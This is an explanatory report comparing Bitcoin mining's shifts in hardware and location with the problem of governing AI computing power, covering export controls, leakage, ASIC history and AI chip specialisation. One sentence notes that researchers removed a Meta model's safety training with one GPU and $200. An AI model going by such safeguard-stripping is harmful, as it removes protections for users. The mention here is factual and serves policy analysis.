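# What Cryptocurrency Mining's Changes of Hardware and Location Imply for Governing AI Computing Power

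## Mining, AI computing and oversight through hardware

Cryptocurrency mining is the use of computers to maintain a digital currency's record of payments in return for new units of the currency. Most of it is for Bitcoin, which launched in 2009. Bitcoin's first miners used home computers, but miners now fill warehouses with machines that can only mine. Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs. The field is young, and many of its proposals are untested against chip owners with a strong reason to evade them. Mining provides more than fifteen years of evidence about how such owners behave, including many whose governments ordered them to stop.

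### How Bitcoin mining works

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. Each holds a full copy of the ledger, and about every ten minutes they add a batch of new payments, called a block. Anyone may propose the next block, but the other computers accept it only with proof that the proposer has done a great deal of computation on it.

The proof comes from a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a number of fixed length. The output looks random, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. A miner combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the formula (Bitcoin's is SHA-256). If the result falls below a target value, the miner has won the block. If not, the miner tries another number. Nobody knows a useful shortcut. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares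 the process to a lottery in which computing power prints the tickets. Checking a winning result takes a fraction of a second.

The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins, an amount that halves about every four years, plus the fees on the payments in the block. Fees are a small part of the income, adding 0.61% to the new coins in the second half of November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

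Bitcoin's software keeps the ten-minute pace without anyone in charge. Every 2,016 blocks, which ought to take 14 days, it resets the difficulty of the puzzle:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ days actually taken)

The 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026 took 13.0 days, so difficulty rose by 7.61%, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. The previous 2,016 had taken 15.4 days, and difficulty had fallen by 9.13%. Multiplying the new difficulty by 2³² (about 4.3 billion) gives the average number of guesses needed to find a block, about 620 sextillion. At one block every ten minutes, the hashrate, or number of guesses per second, is about 1,038 exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is a billion billion guesses. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate this way from the public record of when blocks arrived.

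The adjustment fixes the total that miners earn. At 144 blocks a day they share 450 new bitcoins, however many machines they run, so in late November each petahash per second (PH/s, a thousandth of an exahash) earned 450 ÷ 1,038,600, or about 0.00043 bitcoin a day. If a fifth of the world's machines shut down, blocks would arrive more slowly until the next adjustment, after which each remaining machine would earn 25% more bitcoin than before the shutdown. Closing down miners in one country therefore raises the earnings of miners in all the others.

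Nearly all miners join mining pools, which combine their work and share the rewards. The owner of one recent machine, making 270 trillion guesses a second, would wait about 73 years on average to win a block alone at November's difficulty. A pool's server sends each member an easier version of the puzzle and counts the solutions that come back to estimate how much work the member has done. The four largest pools held more than three quarters of the hashrate in the second half of 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Because every machine has to stay in contact with its pool, the pool's operator can see, at least roughly, where members connect from.

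Whether a miner stays in business depends mostly on the price of electricity. The Cambridge researchers surveyed 49 firms with nearly half of the world's hashrate and found that power made up about 81% of their cash costs. The median firm paid 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and prices ranged from 2 to 6.5 cents. The researchers call bitcoin "a perfectly homogeneous good". It has one price for everybody, so a miner can compete only by spending less.

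The margin was especially thin at the end of 2026. Belov (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* that hashprice, the daily revenue from one unit of hashrate, was $19.04 per PH/s on 6 December. Belov used two machines from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain as examples, assuming power at 5 cents per kWh. The efficiency figures below, in joules per terahash (J/TH, the electricity used per trillion guesses), are calculated from the machines' rated output and power draw.

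| | Antminer S21 XP (newer) | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Hashrate | 270 TH/s | 120 TH/s |
| Power draw | 3,645 W | 2,760 W |
| Efficiency | 13.5 J/TH | 23 J/TH |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Power bill per day | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left over per day | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Break-even power price | 5.88 cents/kWh | 3.45 cents/kWh |

The break-even price in the last row is the hashprice divided by 24 × E, because one PH/s at an efficiency of E joules per terahash draws E kilowatts, or 24 × E kWh a day. Belov's sums leave out pool fees, extra cooling, repairs and the cost of the machines, so the real thresholds are lower. Even so, a firm paying the Cambridge median electricity price would keep its newer machines running and switch the older ones off. The older machines would still make money where power costs 2 or 3 cents per kWh, so their owner has good reason to sell or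 ship them there.

### How AI uses chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step as the system processes a large amount of data. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Developers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of that, but popular models give a great many answers. Company estimates collected in the paper put inference at between 60% and 90% of AI computing.

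Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many calculations in parallel, or on similar chips built for AI. Besides raw speed, a chip needs nearby memory to hold the model's weights and a fast connection between that memory and the processor, or the processor sits idle until data arrives. A large model is also spread over many chips that exchange partial results throughout the calculation, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one place. One cluster from the period, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking.

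Mining needs almost none of this, because each guess is independent of the others and a mining machine exchanges only small messages with its pool. A mining firm could split its machines among ten sheds with poor internet connections and lose very little performance, whereas a company that split up a training cluster this way would, with ordinary methods, lose most of the performance it had paid for.

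### The case for governing AI through hardware

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, first explain why computing power matters. The amount used to train notable AI systems had been doubling roughly every six months since 2010, because more of it reliably produced better models. They then argue that four properties make hardware easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

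Hardware is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips, in buildings that need permits, cooling and a great deal of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated. According to the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

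According to the paper, these properties could help a government do three things better. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what, for instance through an international register of AI chips or reports from cloud companies about their largest customers. The second is allocation, which means steering computing power towards some projects and away from others. The third is enforcement, where the ideas go further and include limiting the links between chips so that nobody can assemble too large a cluster, or making chips that stop working when a licence expires. Its authors disagree about which of these would be desirable, and they treat the more drastic ones as speculative.

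One argument for regulating AI development instead of harmful uses is that development is much easier to see, because a big training run is a single large event that uses a lot of electricity. A finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and once thieves steal it or its owner publishes it, no regulator could reliably find every copy.

The paper concedes that someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an inspector who found one still wouldn't know what it was computing. It also concedes that any fixed threshold catches less over time, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability and each dollar buys more of them. It argues that the most capable models will still take the most hardware. That holds for the frontier, but it is less reassuring about a dangerous ability that was at the frontier three years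 ago. Some AI work has never needed much computing power. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ operations, and researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single GPU and $200.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that spreading training over many sites could make it harder to detect. In 2024 they judged the most dispersed forms technically infeasible, but that judgement now looks dated. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that in early 2026 more than 70 independent operators jointly trained Covenant-72B, a language model that matched commercially deployed open-weight models on standard tests. This was the largest effort of its kind, though small compared with frontier training, and regulators can no longer assume that a capable model was trained at a single large site.

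The authors also worry about abuse. Monitoring computation can expose private lives and trade secrets, and control over chips concentrates power. They would limit governance to industrial-scale AI hardware, which they estimate at roughly one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. They also expect evasion through smuggling, uncontrolled chips and rented access abroad, and in the longer run through rival supply chains. The paper gives little information on how much evasion to expect beyond early reports about China.

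The main hardware rules in force in late 2026 are American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), changes in force since 19 November 2026 also require licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world if they supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, and for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The changes also rescind most of a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

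### Four kinds of movement

Physical shipment and remote access are two of four ways computing can escape a rule. It helps to consider the four separately, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many Chinese miners shipped or sold their machines abroad. The equivalent for AI is a reseller sending chips, legally or not, to a country that could not buy them directly.

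Computing work can also move between sites without any chips moving. A Chinese company, for example, can use remote access to move a training run to Malaysia by renting processors in a data centre there. Mining work moves in the same way, but without anyone arranging it. When miners in one region shut down, the mining difficulty falls, and old machines elsewhere become profitable to run again.

Owners can switch GPUs from mining cryptocurrency to running AI models, but they cannot do the same with Bitcoin mining machines, whose chips compute only SHA-256.

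A mining site can be put to a new use by keeping the building and replacing the machines. Wu describes mining companies leasing their cheap power, cooling and grid connections to AI companies that bring their own chips. A grid connection now takes three to five years to obtain. Eleven listed miners have committed about 2,700 megawatts to such leases. Relocation means moving machines or work to another jurisdiction, and redeployment means putting existing chips or sites to a new use.

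All four can produce leakage, the share of activity cut in one place or use that reappears in another. If a country closes 100 EH/s of mining and 70 EH/s starts up abroad as a result, leakage is 70%. Hashrate abroad might have grown anyway, so the accuracy of a leakage estimate depends on its guess about what would have happened without the ban. How much leakage matters depends on what the government wanted. A government that bans mining to free up electricity can succeed completely even if leakage is 100%, whereas one that restricts AI computing because it fears what a powerful model could do anywhere in the world would achieve nothing at that level of leakage.

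### What makes mining a fair comparison, and where it fails

Sastry and colleagues draw their analogy from uranium, which is controlled through registers and inspections. This is a reasonable guide to what a control regime might look like, but it is less useful for predicting how the people under control would behave, because governments have kept a close hold on nuclear material for decades. Private firms bought mining machines on an open market and put them wherever they paid best, which is also how most AI data centres come about. Mining's public hashrate also lets researchers follow the worldwide effect of a ban almost week by week. AI has no equivalent measure, and Wu found no public source that tracks even how much mining capacity has switched to AI.

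Mining and AI computing differ most obviously in what they produce. A bitcoin is worth the same whether it is mined in Texas or Kazakhstan, and miners have no customers to keep. AI jobs vary, and may involve data that cannot legally leave a country, users who notice delays, or a cluster that is useful only if kept whole. Miners can often switch off when electricity is expensive, while AI data centres, as Wu points out, need a reliable supply. These differences should make AI hardware slower to relocate than mining machines, so the mining record probably overstates how fast data centres would empty after a ban. It may understate how easily the work itself can leave, because customers can rent GPUs on the other side of the world.

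The same difference affects how much a given amount of leakage matters. One exahash that escapes a mining ban is about a thousandth of the network and does no more harm than any other. But a small hidden AI cluster could train the model a government most wanted to prevent, so a leakage rate that would count as a success for a mining ban might be a failure for AI controls.

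## How Bitcoin mining moved to single-purpose chips

Bitcoin miners changed hardware three times in four years. They started in 2009 with their home computers' central processing units (CPUs), switched to graphics cards in 2010 and to reprogrammable chips in 2011, and in 2013 began buying chips that can only solve Bitcoin's puzzle. These single-purpose chips have since become about a thousand times more efficient, and nothing has replaced them. Few computing industries have abandoned general-purpose chips so completely, and the established chip designers had almost no part in the change. Both facts matter to anyone hoping to govern AI by tracking who makes and buys GPUs.

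### From home computers to custom chips

Bitcoin mining repeats one short calculation. Each guess runs SHA-256 twice, and SHA-256 consists mainly of 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. Taylor (2017) explains in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* that ordinary processors do this badly because much of their circuitry exists to speed up irregular programs and is wasted on a loop that never varies. Bitcoin's starting difficulty corresponded to about 7 million guesses a second, which took four to eight processor cores. A fast six-core Intel chip eventually reached 33 million a second.

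A graphics card, or GPU, does arithmetic in parallel, which suits the puzzle much better. According to *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (Cocco and Marchesi, 2016), one miner's graphics-card farm produced its first block in July 2010. Programmers released free mining software for such cards that September and October. AMD's Radeon HD 7970, which cost $450, made 675 million guesses a second, twenty times the Intel chip's rate. Enthusiasts hung five cards over a cheap motherboard with as little memory as possible and connected them with extension cables. Each card drew about 300 watts, and homes could not power many of them, so the larger miners moved into warehouses.

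A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire after buying it. From June 2011, hobbyists used FPGAs to lay out the 64 rounds like a production line that finished one guess per clock cycle. One four-chip board made 860 million guesses a second on 39 watts, but it cost $1,060. Taylor estimates that the electricity savings took a year or two to cover the extra hardware cost, and most FPGA miners barely had that long to recover it.

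An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip whose calculation is fixed at the factory. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, took the first orders for ASIC mining machines in June 2012, at prices that implied 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as graphics cards. Three Chinese founders set up a rival, ASICMiner, the next month, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from controlling Bitcoin. They raised about $160,000 online in August, showed a chip in December and had machines running by mid-February 2013. Another Chinese firm, Avalon, delivered the first ASIC machine to a customer on 30 January 2013, and it earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day. According to Gizmodo's *Digital Drills*, an FPGA rig that went on sale the same month for $2,000 cost more than the Avalon and had a sixtieth of its computing power.

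Advertised figures from this period may be unreliable. Butterfly Labs took nearly a year to clear its orders because its chips used four to eight times more power than planned. In Cocco and Marchesi's price lists, the power use of its machines rises from 1 watt per billion guesses a second in late 2012 to 6 watts in April 2013, shortly before real machines shipped.

The first ASICs easily beat the best graphics cards, despite being made with very old manufacturing technology. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number roughly means smaller transistors that use less electricity. ASICMiner's chips were made with a 130 nm process, a type that leading factories had introduced more than ten years earlier. Yet they used a fortieth as much electricity per guess as AMD's 7970, a graphics card with a 28 nm chip.

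Manufacturers then moved quickly to newer processes. BitFury reached 55 nm in mid-2013, the Swedish firm KnCMiner reached 28 nm that October, and the leading firms were at 16 nm by mid-2015. By 2024 the most advanced mining chips were at 3 nm, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Taylor counts more than 37 attempts to build a Bitcoin ASIC by 2017, most of them by start-ups. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early users organised and financed the industry themselves, and got machines far better than anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could sell them.

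### Why each generation made the last one worthless

The difficulty adjustment fixes miners' total earnings, so each new machine reduces what the others earn. The growth of the hashrate reflects the arrival of better hardware. Song and Aste (2020), in *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased*, found that the number of daily guesses doubled every 33 days from mid-2010 to mid-2011, as graphics cards spread. It then doubled only every 261 days until early 2013, the FPGA period, and every 38 days for two years after ASICs arrived.

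For the owner of a machine, growth like this works as very fast depreciation. Taylor calculates that difficulty rose by an average factor of 1.137 every two weeks between 2009 and 2017. A machine's income in bitcoins shrank by the same factor, so its lifetime income was

first two weeks' income × (1 + 1/1.137 + 1/1.137² + …)

A mining machine earned about 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so a buyer whose order arrived three months late lost more than half of the machine's value.

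An owner switches a mining machine off for good when electricity costs more than the machine's break-even price, which is hashprice ÷ (24 × E), where E is the joules the machine uses per terahash.

Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts hashprice, the daily revenue from one PH/s of mining, in the low $30s in the middle of 2026. The firms in the Cambridge survey ran machines averaging 28.2 J/TH in June 2024. One PH/s of those machines uses 677 kWh a day, so at a hashprice of $32 they break even on electricity at 4.7 cents per kWh. Machines that use 12 J/TH need 288 kWh and break even at 11 cents. One FPGA board in Cocco and Marchesi's paper used 50 joules per billion guesses, or 50,000 J/TH. Boards like that would need 1.2 million kWh to earn the same $32, so their owner would lose money on power costing more than 0.003 cents per kWh.

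The table gives the same calculation for some of the most efficient machines of each period, at $32 and at the $19.04 that Belov reported for 6 December 2026. Song and Aste compiled the efficiencies up to 2020, and the 2024 figure comes from the Cambridge researchers. The dates are release dates, and the CPU and the graphics chip both went on sale before people mined with them.

| Machine | Type | Released | J/TH | Break-even at $32 (cents/kWh) | Break-even at $19.04 (cents/kWh) |
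|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex A9 | CPU | 2007 | 877,193 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| ATI 5870M | GPU | 2009 | 264,550 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| X6500 | FPGA | 2011 | 43,000 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Avalon, first batch | ASIC | Jan 2013 | 9,351 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| KnCMiner Jupiter | ASIC | Oct 2013 | 1,484 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Antminer S9 | ASIC | 2016 | 98 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Antminer S19 Pro | ASIC | 2020 | 30 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
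| Best machine of 2024 | ASIC | 2024 | 12 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Antminer S23 XP Hyd | ASIC | by 2026 | 9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |

The last row relies on a weaker source, MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, which gives the efficiency gain since 2013 as about 827,000-fold because of a unit error. Its 2013 device made 336 million guesses a second on 2.5 watts, or 7,440 J/TH, so the gain is about 827-fold.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the least efficient machine a miner can run without losing money on electricity. At the Cambridge survey's median power price of 4.5 cents, that limit was 29.6 J/TH when hashprice was $32, and 17.6 J/TH when it was $19.04. The most efficient fleet in the 2024 survey averaged 18.0 J/TH, so a firm still running it on median-priced power in December 2026 would have fallen just short of covering its electricity. The industry's fleet as a whole has improved since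 the survey, and its average was already 23.7 J/TH by the end of 2024, according to a Cambridge model.

An old ASIC is scrap once it can't mine at a profit, whereas an old graphics card keeps its other uses even though no electricity is cheap enough for it to mine Bitcoin profitably. By Taylor's figures, miners with a combined hashrate of about 6,000 PH/s shared 1,800 bitcoins a day in July 2017, worth $2,500 each. That is a hashprice of $750 per PH/s per day, at which an S9 could cover its electricity at up to 32 cents per kWh. The limit is now about 0.8 cents. Surplus power sometimes sells for that little, so an S9 may still be worth moving.

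### One large jump, then gains from the factories

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separate two sources of improvement that the table mixes together. From the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, these two Princeton researchers built a model of how much better any chip should get simply from having more and better transistors. They then divided the real improvement by the predicted one:

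specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from transistors

Between the first 130 nm ASICs and the 16 nm chips of 2016, the number of guesses per second from each square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors explain a 307-fold rise, and the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from designing the chip better for its job. Design added nothing in the last two years of that period. The move from CPUs to the first ASICs brought a much larger gain, roughly 1,000-fold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff put the whole gain over a CPU at about 600,000-fold, of which improvement among ASICs accounts for a factor of almost 600.

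Design could still affect which companies survived. BitFury's 55 nm chip used 0.8 joules per billion guesses, while some rivals' 28 nm chips used more than 1.1, and Taylor thinks this helped put two of those rivals out of business. But good design helped about as much as one step forward in manufacturing, and a maker could gain that advantage only once.

Mining ASICs improved quickly at first because they started on manufacturing processes far behind those used by the rest of the chip industry. They went from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, progress that had taken the leading factories about a decade. Once the chips had caught up, their makers had to wait for new processes to be developed. The best machine's efficiency improved 95-fold between January 2013 and June 2016, but only about 11-fold in the ten years after that.

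Fuchs and Wentzlaff also tried to predict where the improvement would end. Assuming 5 nm would be the last manufacturing process, they estimated a final limit between 24 and 82 billion guesses per joule, or 41 to 12 J/TH. The forecast failed. Bitmain's S17, at 36 J/TH, passed the lower limit in April 2019, the year the paper came out, and machines reached the upper one in 2024. One reason is that factories moved on to 3 nm, and another is probably that makers run their chips at very low voltages, as Taylor reported in 2017, which slows each chip but uses less electricity per guess. The Cambridge researchers had collected forecasts of 5.5 J/TH machines for 2025, which look optimistic beside the S23 XP Hyd's 9 J/TH. The split between one large jump and a long dependence on better manufacturing has still held up well.

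This split matters for any government that hopes to control computing through advanced factories. Controlling the leading factories in 2012 would not have stopped the jump to single-purpose chips, because ASICMiner made it for about $160,000 on a process ten years out of date. Such control could have slowed nearly all the improvement in mining machines after 2015, which came mostly from newer processes.

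### Attempts to keep specialised chips out

Specialised hardware reduced the number of miners. In the data from *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun, 2016), the number of miners peaked just before FPGAs went on sale and then fell, while the hashrate kept rising. To avoid the same decline, developers of other cryptocurrencies looked for puzzles on which ASICs would have no advantage.

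Most cryptocurrencies designed to resist custom mining chips (ASICs) relied on puzzles that need a lot of memory. A custom chip can do arithmetic far more cheaply than a graphics card, but its maker has to buy the same memory chips as everybody else. Litecoin, which launched in 2011, used a puzzle called scrypt that needs about 128 kilobytes of memory per guess. That was little enough to fit on the chip itself, and scrypt ASICs were on sale by 2014.

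Ethereum, which started in 2015, required much more memory. Its puzzle, Ethash, requires every miner to build a file of over a gigabyte, which grows by about 8 megabytes roughly every five days. Each guess reads 64 pieces of the file, each 128 bytes long, and the miner learns where the next piece is only after processing the previous one. A guess therefore reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. A graphics card that can read 256 billion bytes a second from its memory can make at most 256 billion ÷ 8,192, or about 31 million, guesses a second, however fast its processor is. Miners got about 30 million from such cards, so memory speed was the limit. Checking an answer takes little memory, because the checker rebuilds only the 64 pieces that the guess used.

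Bitmain announced an Ethash ASIC, the Antminer E3, in 2018. It was rated at 180 million guesses a second on 800 watts, and a well-tuned graphics card of the time used about as much electricity per guess. Ethash's data file kept growing and exceeded the E3's memory in 2020. By 2022 the best Ethash ASICs were perhaps two or three times as efficient as the best graphics cards, and Ethereum stopped mining that September. Ethash did not keep ASICs out, but it limited their advantage to a small multiple, whereas the first Bitcoin ASICs had been some 30 to 40 times better than graphics cards.

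Monero, a currency built for private payments, originally used a puzzle that needed 2 megabytes of memory per guess. In March 2018 Bitmain announced an ASIC for it. Monero's developers changed the puzzle within weeks, and the currency's hashrate dropped sharply, a strong sign that specialised machines had already been mining it in secret. After two more changes, the developers switched in November 2019 to RandomX, which makes the miner's computer generate and run a series of random programs for each guess. The programs mix whole-number and decimal arithmetic, jumps between instructions, and reads from a file of about 2 gigabytes. A chip that does all this well needs nearly everything a normal CPU has, so a designer can remove very little.

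Bitmain released a RandomX machine, the Antminer X5, in 2023. Going by its rating, it made about as many guesses per unit of electricity as a good desktop processor. RandomX has therefore held up better than any earlier attempt to resist single-purpose chips, but this may be partly because Monero is a small currency and mining it never earned enough to attract much effort. That doubt doesn't apply to Ethash, because Ethereum's miners earned about as much as Bitcoin's in 2021.

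A mining puzzle that keeps specialised chips out makes oversight harder, because the work stays on hardware that nobody can usefully register. An inspector who finds a warehouse of Bitcoin ASICs knows what it is for, since the chips have only one use. Monero can be mined efficiently on any server, and criminals mine it on computers they have broken into, often without the owners noticing.

### What made full specialisation possible

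These attempts help to show that one feature of Bitcoin's puzzle that mattered is that it needs almost no memory. The FPGA miners could leave most of the memory off their boards and lose nothing, and ASICs lose much of their advantage on Ethash, where every guess has to wait for memory.

The guesses are also independent of each other, so early graphics-card miners could make do with cheap extension cables, and an ASIC maker can add more copies of the same circuit without designing fast links between chips. A wrong calculation spoils only one guess, so mining can tolerate error rates that few other uses of computers could. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico's *Bitcoin Mining* point out that running a graphics card 50% too fast was worthwhile even if 30% of its results were wrong, since it still produced 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as many correct results as at normal speed.

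Miners also care only about how cheaply a machine makes guesses, so the maker doesn't have to support other software or allow for future methods. A slower chip is fine if it saves power, because the buyer can add more chips. The market has to be large enough to cover the fixed costs, which for Butterfly Labs' first chip included about $500,000 for the masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print circuits. The company took in over half of that amount in advance orders on the first day.

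The puzzle also has to stay the same for long enough to recover the cost of designing a chip for it. Bitcoin's SHA-256 puzzle has not changed since 2009, more because of the people involved than the mathematics. In *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining*, Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013) discuss a proposal by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, made in May 2013, to replace it. They thought a change was likely sooner or later, but warned that people who had invested heavily in ASICs might refuse. Monero's developers could change their puzzle because few people owned ASICs for it, and those owners had kept quiet about them. Once an industry has spent enough on chips for one calculation, its members have a strong reason to keep that calculation in use.

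## How far AI chips can specialise, and what that does to the rules

AI has no calculation as fixed as Bitcoin's puzzle, but AI chips spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers together. As Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a long sequence of these multiplications with small steps in between. Chips that do little else seem to be AI's counterpart of the Bitcoin ASIC. Google has used such chips since 2015 and several other companies now have their own, but GPUs still supply most AI computing.

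### Why the gains are smaller than in mining

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) began as a chip of this kind. Peake says its first version ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that it did 25 to 29 times as much work per unit of electricity as a GPU of the time, not counting the host computer. That is close to the first Bitcoin ASICs' lead over graphics cards. But the TPU could only run models that had already been trained, and it spent much of its time waiting for data. The engineers calculated that it would have been three times as fast with the GPU's faster memory.

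No general AI chip has repeated a lead of that size, partly because Nvidia copied the idea. Since 2017, the company has added AI-specific circuits to each generation of its chips and left much of the graphics hardware out of its data-centre chips (Chen, Shan and Gao, *AWS Challenger*, 2026). Rella's *Close to the metal* (2023) argues that video games and then cryptocurrency mining had already paid for much of the GPU's improvement. Developers also now use numbers of 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. GPUs benefit from this too, and there is little room to shorten the numbers further, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

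Memory limits how much a new design can save. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips packed beside the processor, now makes up nearly two thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's Venkat Somala. A designer who bought the same memory but made every other component ten times cheaper would cut component costs by only about 30%. Makers of Ethash ASICs faced the same limit.

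Large training runs also need fast links between chips, so a rival to Nvidia has to supply a network and the software to run it. Cerebras, an American firm, avoids some of this work by making a single processor, with 4 trillion transistors, from a whole silicon wafer.

Buyers of AI chips, unlike buyers of Bitcoin ASICs, also face the risk that the work itself will change. Among leading AI chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Engineers settle the design well before release, so a chip may have to run models that researchers devise five or six years after its design is settled. Over a period of that length, developers moved to much longer inputs and to "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each word.

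### From GPUs to chips that hold a single model

Designers have settled at different points between a fully programmable chip and one that does a single job.

| Kind of chip | Examples | What it can do | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia Blackwell, AMD MI325X | Train and run any model, and do other computing | Most of the world's AI capacity |
| General AI ASIC | Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Train and run most models | Millions of chips in use |
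| Chip tuned for running models | Google TPU 8i, Groq | Run many models with little delay | Groq-based racks in production |
| Chip for one family of models | Etched Sohu | Run transformers only | Announced in 2024 |
| Chip for one model | Taalas HC1 | Run Llama 3.1 8B | Demonstrated in 2026 |

The best recent test of a general AI ASIC was of Amazon's Trainium3. Chen and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on it and compared its output per dollar of total cost with that of other systems. Trainium3 beat all of them except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin, while Google's TPUs roughly matched Nvidia's previous system, the GB300. Amazon's engineers helped validate the tests, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the result to Amazon's very cheap supply chain. Even if the result is taken at face value, one new generation of GPU can erase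 Trainium3's lead.

Price explains much of the appeal of in-house chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and at a gross margin of 75% it would sell for $25,600. If a cloud company's own chip cost twice as much to make for the same work, the company would still pay only half of Nvidia's price, before paying for design and for partners such as Broadcom. Miners switched from graphics cards to ASICs because ASICs used a small fraction of the electricity. An AI company may instead switch to avoid Nvidia's profit margin, and it could return to Nvidia's chips if Nvidia cut its prices.

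Some companies design chips specifically for running models. Google has split its eighth generation into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models, according to *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Groq, an American start-up, went further and kept the whole model in SRAM, memory built into the processor. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of space. Groq's original chip held 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needed more than 300 chips.

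Nvidia took over Groq's team in a $20 billion deal, and racks based on the Groq design are already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia plans to use them alongside its GPUs, which can hold long documents and large models. Intel and the chip company SambaNova similarly pair a GPU that reads the user's input with a SambaNova chip that writes the answer. In these systems the more specialised chip supplements the GPU, so nobody has to rely on it alone.

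Sohu, a chip from the San Francisco start-up Etched, runs only transformers. Lexicon Labs repeats Etched's claim that it produces 500,000 words a second on a model with 70 billion weights, as much as 160 high-end GPUs. The Toronto start-up Taalas took specialisation to its limit with the HC1, shown in February 2026, which has the weights of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. Taalas says that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for one user, nearly ten times the best alternative, and that it can make a chip for a new model in two months. It had to shorten the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which makes the answers somewhat worse. Neither start-up is on Peake's list of designs with real deployment, which has GPUs, TPUs, Trainium, Cerebras and Groq.

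### Who designs the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. Google came second with its TPUs. It keeps most of them in its own data centres, and they made it the largest owner of AI computing in Epoch AI's data. Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei had smaller shares. Huawei made roughly 6% of the chips in 2025, and Somala expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

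These shares are calculated in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from these theoretical figures.

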